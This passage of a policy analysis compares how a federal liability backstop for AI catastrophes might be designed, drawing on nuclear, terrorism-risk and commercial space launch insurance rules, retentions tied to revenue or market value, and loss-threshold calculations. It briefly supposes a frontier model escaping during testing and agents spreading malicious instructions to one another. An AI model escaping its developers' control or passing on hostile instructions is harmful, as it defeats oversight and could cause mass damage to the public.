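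If premiums only had to cover claims, an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage limit would pay for a total loss every 10 to 17 years. Insurers also charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so they may expect catastrophes less often than that. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford such premiums. But if a law required cover at "reasonable cost", someone would have to decide whether this price is reasonable, and that decision could reduce the primary layer from $500 million to almost nothing.

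Trout and colleagues are more hopeful. They think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on safety standards. Trout's employer currently sells policies that cover up to $50 million. If the forecast is right, a law written like Price-Anderson would raise the primary layer without a new vote in Congress. In nuclear power, however, the primary layer has had no real growth in 67 years under the same wording.

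### Insurers' appetite is not a measure of danger

Under the nuclear rule, officials take the amount of coverage available from a letter the insurers send and write it into a regulation. The rule's main attraction is that officials do not need to estimate how likely a catastrophe is or how much damage it would do. Any method based on expected damage would require a convincing model of AI catastrophes, which nobody has built yet.

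This works smoothly because one pool sells all the cover and publishes its limit. AI has no such pool. Developers negotiate their policies privately, and two policies with the same limit can exclude very different things. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered using captives, but a captive's policy limit reflects only how much the parent company chose to set aside. Congress would probably have to create a pool before it could see how much cover the market will sell.

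A more serious problem is that insurers offer less cover when a risk frightens or confuses them. If one developer's models were unusually dangerous and insurers would sell it only $50 million of cover, the public backstop would start paying once losses passed $50 million, while a safer competitor might have to insure ten times as much. CSIS also cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate the most capable models because developers restrict access to them.

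A disaster could have the same effect on the whole market. After the September 11 attacks, Trout notes, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Under a rule based on reasonable cost, a similar price increase after an AI catastrophe would lower the required insurance just when the danger had become obvious, and taxpayers would start paying at a lower level of loss.

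The nuclear scheme has avoided both problems so far. Every large reactor site must carry the same amount of insurance, so an operator that insurers rejected could not lawfully run its plant. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the pool has supplied cover for more than 60 years without the swings common in other insurance markets. Congress could create similar protections for AI by requiring all frontier developers to carry the same amount, prohibiting reductions in that amount, and barring uninsured developers from releasing new models. But AI developers currently need no federal licence that a regulator could withhold. Trout also warns that stopping all AI development because nobody will insure it would be a pyrrhic victory.

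Insurers' limits are an especially poor guide to where the backstop should start for rich developers. A small company with $20 million of assets can pay victims far more if it carries $500 million of insurance. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has assets in the hundreds of billions. If public money began to pay after the first $500 million, Alphabet's shareholders would escape losses they could easily have borne. Insurers' limits can reasonably determine how much insurance a developer must carry, but they are no reason to start public money at the same point. A law could require the developer to pay a further layer of losses itself before the backstop pays.

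### Whether insurers would make developers more careful

Supporters have a good reply to part of this criticism. An insurer that stands to lose $500 million will want to inspect the developer and charge it more if it is careless. The developer then pays for its risks every year, not only after a catastrophe.

The high prices that insurers quote for AI could make this effect surprisingly strong. In the earlier example, a test costing $2 million a year would save a developer with a $500 million retention only $500,000 a year. Suppose the developer instead has a $500 million insurance policy that costs 8% of the limit, or $40 million a year. The test cuts the risk by a tenth, so if the insurer lowered the premium in proportion, the developer would save $4 million a year, twice what the test costs.

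The $300 million safety programme, which halves the risk, would save only $20 million in premiums. A $2 billion policy at the same premium rate would raise the saving to $80 million, still far less than the programme costs. Insurance could therefore get developers to adopt cheap precautions that a retention of the same size would not, but expensive ones would need some other incentive. This assumes that the insurer can see the precaution and knows how much it reduces the risk.

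Nuclear insurers seem to manage this fairly well. According to Trout, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge based on what the inspectors find. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the industry's own oversight body. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that the insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

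This is evidence that insurers can recognise a dangerous plant without a long record of losses, but weaker evidence that they make plants safer. The NRC and the industry's oversight body inspect the same reactors, so it is hard to tell whose pressure led to an improvement. Insurers also apply little financial pressure. An average site pays about $1.5 million a year in premiums, so even doubling that is unlikely to decide whether the operator makes an expensive repair. Because the pool never pays more than $500 million, it gains nothing if an operator reduces the damage from a possible accident from $200 billion to $20 billion.

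Trout's 2024 paper argues that an AI pool would behave like the nuclear one. With no loss history to rely on, it would have to study the technology itself. It would also have little competition, so it could pay for safety research and give advice without losing the benefit to rival insurers. The later article warns that a single insurer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by what a company's industry normally does. This is another reason Trout favours strict liability.

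Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for only shallow security measures, and enforced them inconsistently. A single AI pool would not face that competition, but it would also have difficulty seeing what its customers do. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Premiums based on a company's size and the uses of its products could still discourage it from deploying models too widely, but they would not reward it for buying the $2 million test.

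Some AI insurers have begun to check their customers more closely. The company that employs Trout insures only businesses that pass an audit against its safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators repeat tests every quarter. Most cyber insurers never required this much. But auditing a business's AI agent is a much smaller task than judging whether a frontier developer's next model could help someone build a biological weapon.

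## Scaling the retention to revenue or market value

The retention could be a percentage of the developer's revenue or market value, so that a catastrophe hurts large and small firms about equally. A fixed sum can't do this. A company that makes $100 billion a year in profit could earn back a $1 billion retention in under four days, while a startup with $500 million in the bank could not pay it at all. If the retention were 20% of annual revenue, for example, a developer with $2 billion of revenue would bear the first $400 million of a loss, and one with $50 billion would bear the first $10 billion.

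Under the U.S. Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers already bear a retention of this kind, which depends on the premiums they collect.

### How the terrorism programme sets the deductible

Each insurer's deductible is 20% of its direct earned premium from the previous year. Direct earned premium is the money customers paid for cover the insurer has already provided, before it passes any on to reinsurers. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) lists the kinds of commercial insurance that count toward this premium, including fire, workers' compensation, aircraft and product liability.

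Congress started with a much lower rate. The original Act set the deductible at 7% of premium for 2003, 10% for 2004 and 15% for 2005. When Congress extended the programme in 2005, it set the rate at 17.5% for 2006 and 20% for 2007, and it has not changed the rate since. An insurer with a steady $1 billion of eligible premium therefore had a deductible of $70 million in 2003 and $200 million in 2007.

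The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* explains that after an attack, insurers would first pay their customers. The Treasury Secretary would then have to certify the attack as terrorism, which requires more than $5 million in losses. If certified attacks cost the whole insurance industry more than $200 million in a year, the Treasury reimburses each insurer for 80% of its losses above its own deductible, and the insurer bears the other 20%. Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for insured losses above $100 billion a year.

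### One insurer's claim

Suppose a certified attack costs two insurers $1 billion each, and one of them is four times the size of the other.

| | Larger insurer | Smaller insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible premium last year | $2 billion | $500 million |
| Loss from the attack | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Deductible, 20% of premium | $400 million | $100 million |
| Loss above the deductible | $600 million | $900 million |
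| Treasury pays 80% of that | $480 million | $720 million |
| Insurer pays 20% of that | $120 million | $180 million |
| Insurer's total cost | $520 million | $280 million |
| Total cost as a share of premium | 26% | 56% |

The deductible costs both insurers the same share of their premium, but the attack as a whole hurts the smaller one twice as much, because the 20% share above the deductible depends on the size of the loss, not the size of the insurer. An AI backstop with the same design would have the same effect. After a $100 billion catastrophe, a developer with a $400 million retention would owe almost $20 billion more for its 20% share of the rest. That would give it a reason to limit the damage, but only until it ran out of money.

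The trigger can also hurt small firms. Suppose an attack costs the industry $150 million, and $90 million of that falls on an insurer with a $20 million deductible. The Treasury pays nothing, because the industry's losses are below the $200 million trigger.

The Treasury would eventually get its money back after most attacks. If the industry's insured losses stay below a set amount ($42.7 billion in 2022), the Treasury must recover 140% of what it paid through surcharges on commercial insurance policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*. In the example, it would pay the two insurers $1.2 billion and later collect $1.68 billion. But every business that buys eligible insurance would pay the surcharge, whether or not its own insurer had been careless.

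An insurer may not bear its whole deductible, because it can buy reinsurance for that layer. After the September 11 attacks, reinsurers reimbursed about two-thirds of the roughly $59 billion in insured losses (in 2024 dollars), according to the Federal Insurance Office.

### Very small deductibles for captives

Critics of the programme object that a company's captive insurer can get a very small deductible, and some captives do. Sartain (2025) told a House subcommittee in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* that deductibles range from under $1 million for captives and small mutual insurers to more than $1 billion for the largest insurers.

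Suppose a company's captive collects $2 million a year in eligible premiums and insures the company's $1 billion headquarters. If an attack destroys the building, the captive pays its $400,000 deductible plus 20% of the remaining loss, about $200 million in total, and the Treasury pays about $800 million. If the larger insurer in the table had covered the same building, the Treasury would have paid only $480 million. Using a captive costs the public an extra $320 million, at least until the Treasury collects its surcharges.

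The 20% share limits the advantage, since the captive still has to pay $200 million. If it cannot, the parent company bears the unpaid part of its own claim. A small deductible is also reasonable for a small mutual insurer that could not bear a larger one. The programme has never paid a claim, so no captive has used it this way.

The problem would be worse for AI if Congress copied the deductible word for word. A developer whose captive insurer collected $50 million in premiums would have a deductible of $10 million, and could lower it further by having the captive charge less. Basing the retention on the developer's own revenue would prevent this.

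### The 2026 vote on raising the insurers' share

The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it through 2034, as Carrier Management reported. The bill leaves the deductible, the trigger and the federal share unchanged, but raises the loss required for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029. An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), would have raised it to $25 million. The increase to $10 million does little more than offset inflation since 2002.

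Two members of the House Financial Services Committee supported a stricter amendment, which Hermann describes in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. It would have raised the trigger to $250 million, cut the federal share from 80% to 70%, and shortened the extension to five years. It also called for a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The committee rejected it 49 to 2. With the lower federal share, the larger insurer in the table would have paid $580 million instead of $520 million.

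The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28, after a 24–0 committee vote (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The two bills differ, so Congress still had to agree on one text. Over the summer, Senator Dave McCormick had offered a version without any of the House's changes (Miller, *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization*). House leaders scheduled a vote on McCormick's Senate bill for December 8, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Newsroom America, *House Returns Tuesday to Vote on Postal Facility Namings*, 2026). If the House passes it unchanged, the Senate will not need to vote again.

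Congress has raised the private share before. It nearly tripled the deductible rate between 2003 and 2007, cut the federal share from 90% to 80%, and raised the trigger from $50 million in 2006 to $200 million in 2020. But it wrote the first increases into the original Act, when insurers badly wanted the programme, and made the later ones when it renewed the law. By 2026 the programme had paid no claims, so members of Congress could not point to a large cost to taxpayers, and the insurance industry was lobbying for a quick extension.

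The 49–2 vote is imperfect evidence, because some members may have objected to the shorter extension or the possible fee. Still, the amendment was modest and won almost no support. If Congress started an AI backstop with a low retention and planned to raise it later, putting the increases and their dates in the first statute would be safer.

An advantage of setting the retention as a percentage is that it grows with the industry without another vote. The Federal Insurance Office says that growing premiums and changes in the law have moved more of the potential losses from the government to private insurers. By contrast, the primary insurance layer for nuclear power has not kept up with inflation.

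### Whether the programme has made anyone careless

Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard under the terrorism programme, but insurance claims cannot provide any, because no attack has ever led to a federal payment. The deductible is also a weak test of whether a retention encourages care, because it falls on insurers, who do not guard the buildings. It can improve security only if insurers charge careful owners less.

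Insurers have little room to offer discounts on terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers other than captives earned $64.1 billion for this cover between 2003 and 2025, or 1% to 2% of their premiums in the eligible kinds of insurance. At that rate, a business that spends $500,000 a year on such insurance pays $5,000 to $10,000 for the terrorism part. Even if its insurer dropped that charge entirely, the business would save less than the cost of a night guard.

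The Treasury charges nothing in advance for its layer of terrorism cover, which probably lowers the price, though cover might be cheap without a backstop too because attacks are rare. Its surcharges after an attack would not depend on whether a building was guarded. According to Hermann, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised in a 2025 report on cyberterrorism that any federal response to such attacks should include security requirements or incentives. That advice would make little sense if a deductible alone kept policyholders careful.

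Unlike these insurers, an AI developer controls the dangerous activity itself. If its retention were 20% of its revenue, it could reduce its expected payment by testing its models more carefully, without waiting for an insurer to notice. So the weak incentives under the terrorism programme are not a strong argument against a scaled retention for developers.

### What revenue measures

The obvious objection to the analogy is that revenue doesn't track risk the way premiums do. An insurer charges more to cover a riskier building, but a developer's revenue depends on what it has sold. A model that writes advertising copy for millions of businesses may earn far more than one that can design a virus.

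But in practice, premium is a poor measure of terrorism risk too. Between 98% and 99% of the premium in the eligible kinds of insurance pays for other risks, such as fires and workplace injuries. An insurer of warehouses in Nebraska has the same deductible as an insurer of Manhattan office towers if their eligible premiums are equal. The deductible mostly reflects how large a loss an insurer can absorb. Revenue could indicate the same for developers, but less reliably, because regulators require insurers to hold capital against the policies they sell, whereas a developer can have $20 billion of revenue, spend all of it on computing power and have little left for victims.

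A retention that hurts every developer equally also does not make them all equally careful. In the earlier example, the $2 million yearly test was worth buying only at a retention above $2 billion. If the retention were 20% of revenue, a developer would need more than $10 billion in revenue for the test to be worth buying. The $300 million safety programme, which broke even at a retention of $60 billion, would need $300 billion in revenue to break even. The retention needed to justify each measure depends on the damage a model could do and the cost of preventing it, and neither is smaller just because the developer is small.

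A retention scaled to revenue weakens the incentive to be careful most when a developer has plenty of money but few sales. A low retention matters less for a small developer with few assets, because raising the retention above the value of those assets would not make the developer more careful.

### Dangerous models with little revenue

Suppose a startup has raised $5 billion from investors and is still training its first model. It has no revenue, so a retention scaled to revenue would be zero. If the model escapes during testing and causes a catastrophe, the startup keeps its $5 billion while the government pays from the first dollar, or from the first dollar above any private insurance. Without the backstop, claimants could have sought the whole $5 billion.

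A company that lets anyone download its model for free has a similar advantage. Users can run copies on their own computers without paying the company, so widespread use may not increase its retention. But someone could use any of those copies to help commit a crime, and the company cannot recall them.

Revenue can also stay flat while use of a paid product grows. If a developer halves its prices and customers use its model twice as much, its revenue doesn't change. By contrast, an insurer that doubled the number of similar buildings it covered would normally collect about twice the premium.

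Congress could add a minimum, so that every developer bears $500 million or 20% of its revenue, whichever is larger. The startup with $5 billion would then bear at least $500 million. But a startup with $50 million could not pay the minimum, which would bring back the original problem. A lower minimum for firms with fewer assets would help, but the retention would then depend on assets as well as revenue.

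### Large companies with other businesses

The opposite problem arises when a frontier developer belongs to a much larger company. Suppose a group has $400 billion of revenue, almost all from advertising and phones, and its AI laboratory sells a model as dangerous as that of an independent rival with $10 billion of revenue. The group's retention is $80 billion, while the rival's is $2 billion.

This result is defensible because the group can pay far more, and every dollar it does not pay after a large enough catastrophe falls on the rival firms, taxpayers or victims. An $80 billion retention would also make the $300 million safety programme worthwhile, if the group had $80 billion in reachable assets. The result looks unfair mainly because the rival's retention is low.

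But the group would have a strong reason to move its laboratory into a separate company. At a 1% annual risk of a $100 billion catastrophe, cutting the retention from $80 billion to $2 billion would save the group an expected $780 million a year. A law would therefore have to count the revenue of parent companies and affiliates. Congress could instead count only revenue from AI, as the terrorism programme counts only certain kinds of insurance. Someone would then have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from AI.

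### Growth that outruns last year's figure

The terrorism programme bases the retention on the previous year's premium, which works well enough for an established insurer whose business changes slowly. AI developers can grow much faster. Suppose a developer's revenue triples every year at a steady pace. By the end of December, its annualised revenue is about five times the previous calendar year's revenue. A retention of 20% of the previous year's revenue is then only about 4% of current annualised revenue.

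Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four would reduce the error to about 13%, but quarterly figures are easier to manipulate. A developer could delay a large contract by a few weeks, and a private company may not publish quarterly accounts at all. Outdated revenue can also set the retention too high. If a developer loses most of its customers to a rival, it may no longer be able to pay a retention based on last year's revenue.

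Tying the retention to revenue would do little to discourage growth, which is a common worry about revenue-based charges. An extra $1 billion of revenue would raise the retention by $200 million and, at a 1% annual risk of a loss that large, would cost the developer an expected $2 million a year. Because this added cost is so small, the rule would also do almost nothing to stop a developer from deploying a risky model too widely.

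### Market value

Scaling the retention to market value, the price investors put on all of a company's shares, solves some of these problems. If the retention were 5% of market value, a developer worth $500 billion would bear the first $25 billion of a loss even with only $20 billion of revenue, and in good times it could raise that money by selling new shares. A laboratory with no sales would also have a retention if investors thought its work was valuable. A company's market value may also rise when it announces a more capable model, long before its revenue grows, so market value could track danger somewhat more closely than revenue.

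Market value also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If a stock market crash halved the developer's value, its retention would fall from $25 billion to $12.5 billion even though its models were as risky as before. Using an average over the previous year would smooth out such swings, but for a fast-growing company the average would again be out of date.

Private companies have no daily share price, so the best evidence of their value is usually the price in their last funding round, which may be many months old. Investors in these rounds also tend to receive preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company fails. Multiplying the price of those shares by the total number of shares can therefore overstate the company's value. Basing the retention on this valuation would give founders a reason to accept a lower headline price in exchange for other terms. However,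 at a 1% annual risk, reducing the valuation by $100 billion would save only $50 million a year on average.

The most serious difficulty is that a catastrophe would probably destroy much of the value the retention is based on. Suppose an accident cuts the developer's value from $500 billion to $50 billion, before counting what it owes for the damage. If the law uses the new value, the retention drops from $25 billion to $2.5 billion, and taxpayers pay more because the company lost so much value. The law would therefore have to use a value from before the accident. The developer would then owe $25 billion, and would have to give new investors half of the company to raise that much by selling shares. If its value had fallen to $20 billion, no sensible investor would buy shares to cover a $25 billion debt, and at least $5 billion of the retention would go unpaid.

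In that last case, the retention would also give the owners little extra reason to take care. They would lose $480 billion from the collapse in value alone, and the retention could take only the remaining $20 billion. A market-value retention affects owners more when the company would keep most of its value after a catastrophe, as a conglomerate might if its AI laboratory were a small part of the business.

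## Setting the attachment point from an estimated maximum loss

A startup still training its first model would have no retention under a rule based on revenue, however dangerous the model. American law for commercial rockets avoids this problem by basing the retention on the damage that each launch could do. Before each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss whose estimated probability meets a chosen threshold. The launch company must be able to cover that amount, and the government promises to pay the next few billion dollars of claims.

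An AI law built this way would make the developer bear a larger first layer of losses for a model that could help someone design a virus than for one that can only write advertising copy, regardless of how much each model earned. But setting that layer requires estimating how likely each size of loss is, which the FAA can do for a rocket but nobody has yet done convincingly for a frontier model. A small change in the assumptions could move the developer's layer by tens of billions of dollars.

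### The layers behind a rocket launch

Congress created the scheme in 1988, partly because taxpayers were already exposed. Two space treaties make a country liable for damage that its launches do to other countries (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*, 2025).

The rule, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, defines the maximum probable loss as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the activity. A loss to outsiders counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least 1 in 10 million. For government property and the government workers involved, the threshold is 1 in 100,000, so the required amount is lower for the same danger. According to the FAA's *Report to Congress*, the thresholds differ because the government accepts more risk in supporting launches than the uninvolved public does.

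The FAA cannot require a company to carry more than $500 million in insurance for claims by third parties, or more than $100 million for government property. Either cap drops to the most insurance available on the world market at reasonable cost, if that is lower.

Above the required amount, the government covers outsiders' claims up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. This was about $3.1 billion in 2017, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017), and inflation has probably raised it to a little over $4 billion since. Congress must still appropriate the money before the government can pay. The coverage also has an expiry date, which Congress has postponed many times, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. The latest extension, in the defence bill of December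 2024, runs through September 2028, SpaceNews reported.

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss for a launch at $100 million, and debris then does $600 million of damage to a town. The company's insurers pay $100 million and the government pays $500 million. If the damage were $10 billion, the government would pay only about $4 billion, and the company would owe the remaining $6 billion or so. Under launch law, the company bears losses above the government's limit, although many launch companies could not pay them.

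The required insurance must pay from the first dollar, unless the company sets aside enough money to cover any deductible. In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee that advised the agency mentions launch companies that deposited the entire amount in an account instead of buying insurance. A rich AI developer could do the same. It would then bear the whole first layer itself, and victims could be sure that the money existed.

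### From simulated crashes to a dollar figure

The government originally used a simple calculation. Analysts estimated the area over which falling debris would hit people in the open and multiplied it by the local population density. Near the launch site, they increased the result by half to allow for fires and collapsing buildings. They then counted $3 million for each casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, and added half of that total for property damage.

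The FAA stopped using this method in April 2015 and finished its replacement in January 2016, although GAO dates the change to April 2016. The new method is a form of catastrophe modelling, which insurers also use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Software simulates thousands of accidents in which the rocket fails at different moments and in different ways, each with its own probability. For every accident, it calculates where the fragments land and how many people they kill or seriously injure. Adding up the probabilities gives a curve showing the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The FAA makes a similar curve for property.

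Suppose the curve for one launch shows a 1-in-1-million chance of at least 10 casualties and a 1-in-10-million chance of at least 30. The FAA's threshold is 1 in 10 million, so the company needs $90 million of cover for 30 casualties, plus whatever the property curve adds.

The $3 million value per casualty affects the requirement almost as much as the simulation does. FAA staff told the committee that casualties, not property, determine about 80% of the amounts required for flights. Doubling the value would nearly double most requirements, and in the example would raise $90 million to $180 million. The FAA has used $3 million since 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident and officials chose a higher figure to be safe. Inflation alone would have raised it to about $8 million by 2024. A research institute hired by the FAA suggested roughly doubling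 the $3 million. The committee wanted to keep it, partly because injuries usually cost less than deaths, though it also cited an average of $5.2 million for a death in American general aviation.

### The dispute over the threshold

In 1996, officials believed that a launch from a federal site had at most about a 1-in-1-million chance of hurting an outsider. If they had used 1 in 1 million as the threshold, the maximum probable loss would have been zero and launch companies would have needed no liability insurance. The officials thought Congress wanted companies to carry "a reasonable and measurable amount", so they chose a stricter threshold, 1 in 10 million, that would require some insurance. Simulations can show that one launch is more dangerous than another, but the threshold used to convert that danger into dollars was a policy choice.

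The 2024 committee proposed loosening the threshold to 1 in 1 million. Its 29 voting members included SpaceX, Blue Origin, insurers and brokers, and none of them voted against the report. The committee said required amounts are often around $100 million, and it called $300 million to $400 million "unreasonable and most likely unachievable" across the whole industry. In the example above, its proposal would reduce the company's cover from $90 million to $30 million, and the government would start paying at $30 million.

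The committee's main argument is that the insurance threshold should be 1 in 1 million because the FAA's safety rules already use that figure as the limit on an individual's risk. But there is no obvious reason for the two numbers to be equal, since, as the committee acknowledges, the safety limit concerns one person's chance of being hurt, while the insurance threshold concerns the total damage.

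The committee also points to about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved person. This is a good safety record, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of such an injury is below about 1 in 330 per launch. Settling the dispute between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million would take a far longer record.

The committee's complaint about secrecy is stronger. It asked for the reports by the contractor that extended the FAA's software, and the FAA refused without giving a reason. Launch companies cannot check the method or learn which building or failure accounts for most of their required cover. If they knew, they could change the site or the flight path and lower both the danger and the premium. The committee asked the FAA to publish its method, give each company a breakdown of its estimate, and pay for an independent review. An AI regulator that kept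 its method secret would lose much of the benefit of basing the layer on danger, because developers would not know which safeguards would lower their estimated losses.

GAO, more concerned about taxpayers, concluded in a 2017 report that the $3 million figure was probably too low, which exposes the government to more risk than Congress intended. It also found that the new casualty model and a lower estimate of property damage had both tended to reduce the insurance companies must buy. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) criticised the FAA for changing its method without re-examining the thresholds. The FAA had not estimated how the change would affect premiums or the government's potential bill, so it could not show that either side was bearing the right share.

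The FAA has been slow to respond. By 2021 it had decided with its advisory committee to value a casualty at $5 million, but it postponed the change. Three of GAO's four recommendations from 2018 remain open. The FAA told GAO in May 2026 that it had dealt with the fourth by choosing one preferred simulation tool. The agency proposed five changes to its launch rules in October (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*) and three more in November (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026), but all of them concern safety licensing, not insurance. In August 2026 the insurance rule still set the threshold at 1 in 10 million.

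### What a tenfold change would do for AI

A rocket accident can hurt only the people within reach of its debris, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of businesses, and a virus could spread around the world. The probability of AI losses might therefore fall only slowly as their size increases, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail.

A common model of such a tail sets the chance of a loss greater than x at k/x^a, where k and a are constants. A smaller a makes very large losses more likely. If q is the threshold probability, the maximum probable loss is (k/q)^(1/a). Raising q tenfold therefore divides the maximum probable loss by 10^(1/a), which is 10 when a is 1 and about 3.2 when a is 2.

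Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The table shows where the backstop would attach under different thresholds.

| Yearly threshold | Attachment point if a is 1 | Attachment point if a is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion |
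| 1 in 10 million | $100 trillion | $316 billion |

Moving the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would relieve the developer of up to $90 billion if a is 1. The same tenfold change for a rocket might involve less than $100 million. The rocket reduction could still be larger as a proportion, since officials in 1996 expected the change to reduce the required amount to zero. But an error in the rocket threshold could never cost either side very much.

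The expected cost to taxpayers would change less than these figures suggest. If a is 1 and no loss can exceed $10 trillion, lowering the attachment point from $100 billion to $10 billion raises that cost from about $46 million a year to $69 million. Most of it comes from the part of losses above $100 billion, which the government would pay under either attachment point.

The FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million is too strict to be useful for AI. At that probability, the two columns differ by a factor of more than 300, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about a, and the higher figure is close to a year's output of the world economy. At 1 in 1,000, the columns differ by a factor of about three. An AI law should use a much looser threshold than the launch rule, because people estimate 1-in-1,000 risks badly but can hardly estimate 1-in-10-million risks at all. The public would pay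 more often as a result, about once every 200 years with five developers at a 1-in-1,000 yearly threshold. The FAA authorised 113 launches and reentries in the 2023 fiscal year, and at that rate its threshold implies a federal payment less than once in 88,000 years.

Congress would also have to say what period the threshold covers. The required insurance for an orbital launch usually ends about a month after the launch, but a model may run for years, and downloaded copies have no end date. If Congress applied a threshold of 1 in 1,000 to a model's five-year life rather than to each year, the yearly threshold would be about 1 in 5,000. With *a* = 1, the attachment point would rise from $10 billion to $50 billion.

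If an AI scheme copied the $500 million cap, the estimate would have no effect, because every figure in the table is above $500 million and every dangerous model would have the same $500 million layer. The alternative cap, the amount of insurance available at a reasonable cost, could reduce the layer further, since private insurers offer so little catastrophe cover for AI. An AI scheme would need a much higher cap, and the developer would have to pay most of the layer from its own money.

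Developers might also ask for an exception for risks that insurers refuse to cover. The committee wants the government to pay from the first dollar for nuclear accidents involving approved rocket payloads, because space insurers exclude them. Existing AI insurance policies probably exclude failures of critical infrastructure. If Congress accepted the same argument for AI, the attachment point for a power grid disaster would fall to zero, even if the developer could pay billions.

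### Whether anyone can estimate the curve

For a rocket, the FAA knows the planned trajectory, can calculate how debris falls, and has a map of where people live. It can also learn from earlier failures how rockets break up. For a frontier model, much of the damage can't be calculated from physical laws, because it would depend on what criminals try to do with the model, which tools its users connect it to, and how quickly other people notice.

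Catastrophe modellers can model some AI risks better than others. Trout and colleagues note that three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and that cyber insurers have modelled failures at such companies for years. Modellers have much less evidence about malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, or about agents that set off a chain reaction like the automated trading behind a stock market flash crash. Researchers have demonstrated such problems on a small scale, but none has caused a catastrophic loss. Trout and colleagues think it is too early to estimate how often chain reactions among agents will happen or how much damage they will do.

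A regulator could divide the problem into what a model can do, what a disaster would cost, and how likely it is. Capability tests can help with the first. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use test scores in place of missing claims data, much as cyber insurers can use the results of simulated break-ins. If a model cannot help an expert plan an attack on a power grid, the regulator can give that disaster less weight. If it can, the test still does not show how many people will try or how many will succeed.

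Scenario modelling can estimate the cost. If an attack cuts power to 10 million homes and businesses for five days, and each loses an average of $600 a day, the damage is $30 billion. Engineers and economists could debate each of these three numbers and correct them after real blackouts. Trout and colleagues want the Federal Insurance Office, the governing council of Lloyd's of London and the main British insurance regulator to commission or prompt scenarios for AI catastrophes, and say much of the modelling has yet to be built.

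The probability would have to come largely from expert judgment, which Trout would also use to price a government fee. Suppose a regulator asks five experts for the yearly chance that one developer causes more than $10 billion of damage, and they answer 1 in 10,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 20. The median is 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 1 in 90 because the highest estimate is so much larger than the rest. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a equal to 1, the attachment point would be $10 billion using the median and about $110 billion using the average. The law would have to specify how to combine the answers before the experts gave them, because otherwise the choice of method would become a dispute over about $100 billion.

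### A rough estimate or an arbitrary sum

The objection to this approach is that the likelihood and size of extreme losses are unknown, so a calculation would only make a guess look scientific. AI also changes too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so claims data will always come from weaker systems than the ones on sale.

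A new model can also make an estimate obsolete even if nothing goes wrong. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Any earlier estimate of cyber losses would have needed revision. The FAA has up to 90 days to issue an estimate after receiving all the information it needs, and an AI regulator that took as long might finish shortly before the developer's next release.

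But a fixed sum has the same problem. If a developer's risk followed the curve in the table, the government would pay about once a century for that developer alone under a $1 billion retention. Congress would have chosen a threshold of 1 in 100 without discussing it. A published estimate would at least let critics challenge the assumptions and the regulator correct them. The FAA's first method was crude, but the government used it to run the launch scheme for more than 20 years before replacing it with a better one.

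The record of nuclear insurers supports this reply up to a point. Their estimate of one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation held up well, but it covered only how often accidents happen, not how large the worst would be. It is some evidence that specialists can judge risks of around 1 in several hundred, but it does not show whether they can judge risks of 1 in 10 million.

How well the estimates worked would also depend on the developers, who hold most of the information. If insurance costs 8% of the policy limit a year, lowering a developer's required cover from $500 million to $100 million saves it $32 million a year. The developer could get that saving by adding safeguards or by skipping a test that would have revealed a danger. Launch companies must give the FAA the data it asks for, keep the information accurate and report changes promptly. An AI law would need to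 impose the same duties on developers, and the regulator should treat a missing test as a bad result.

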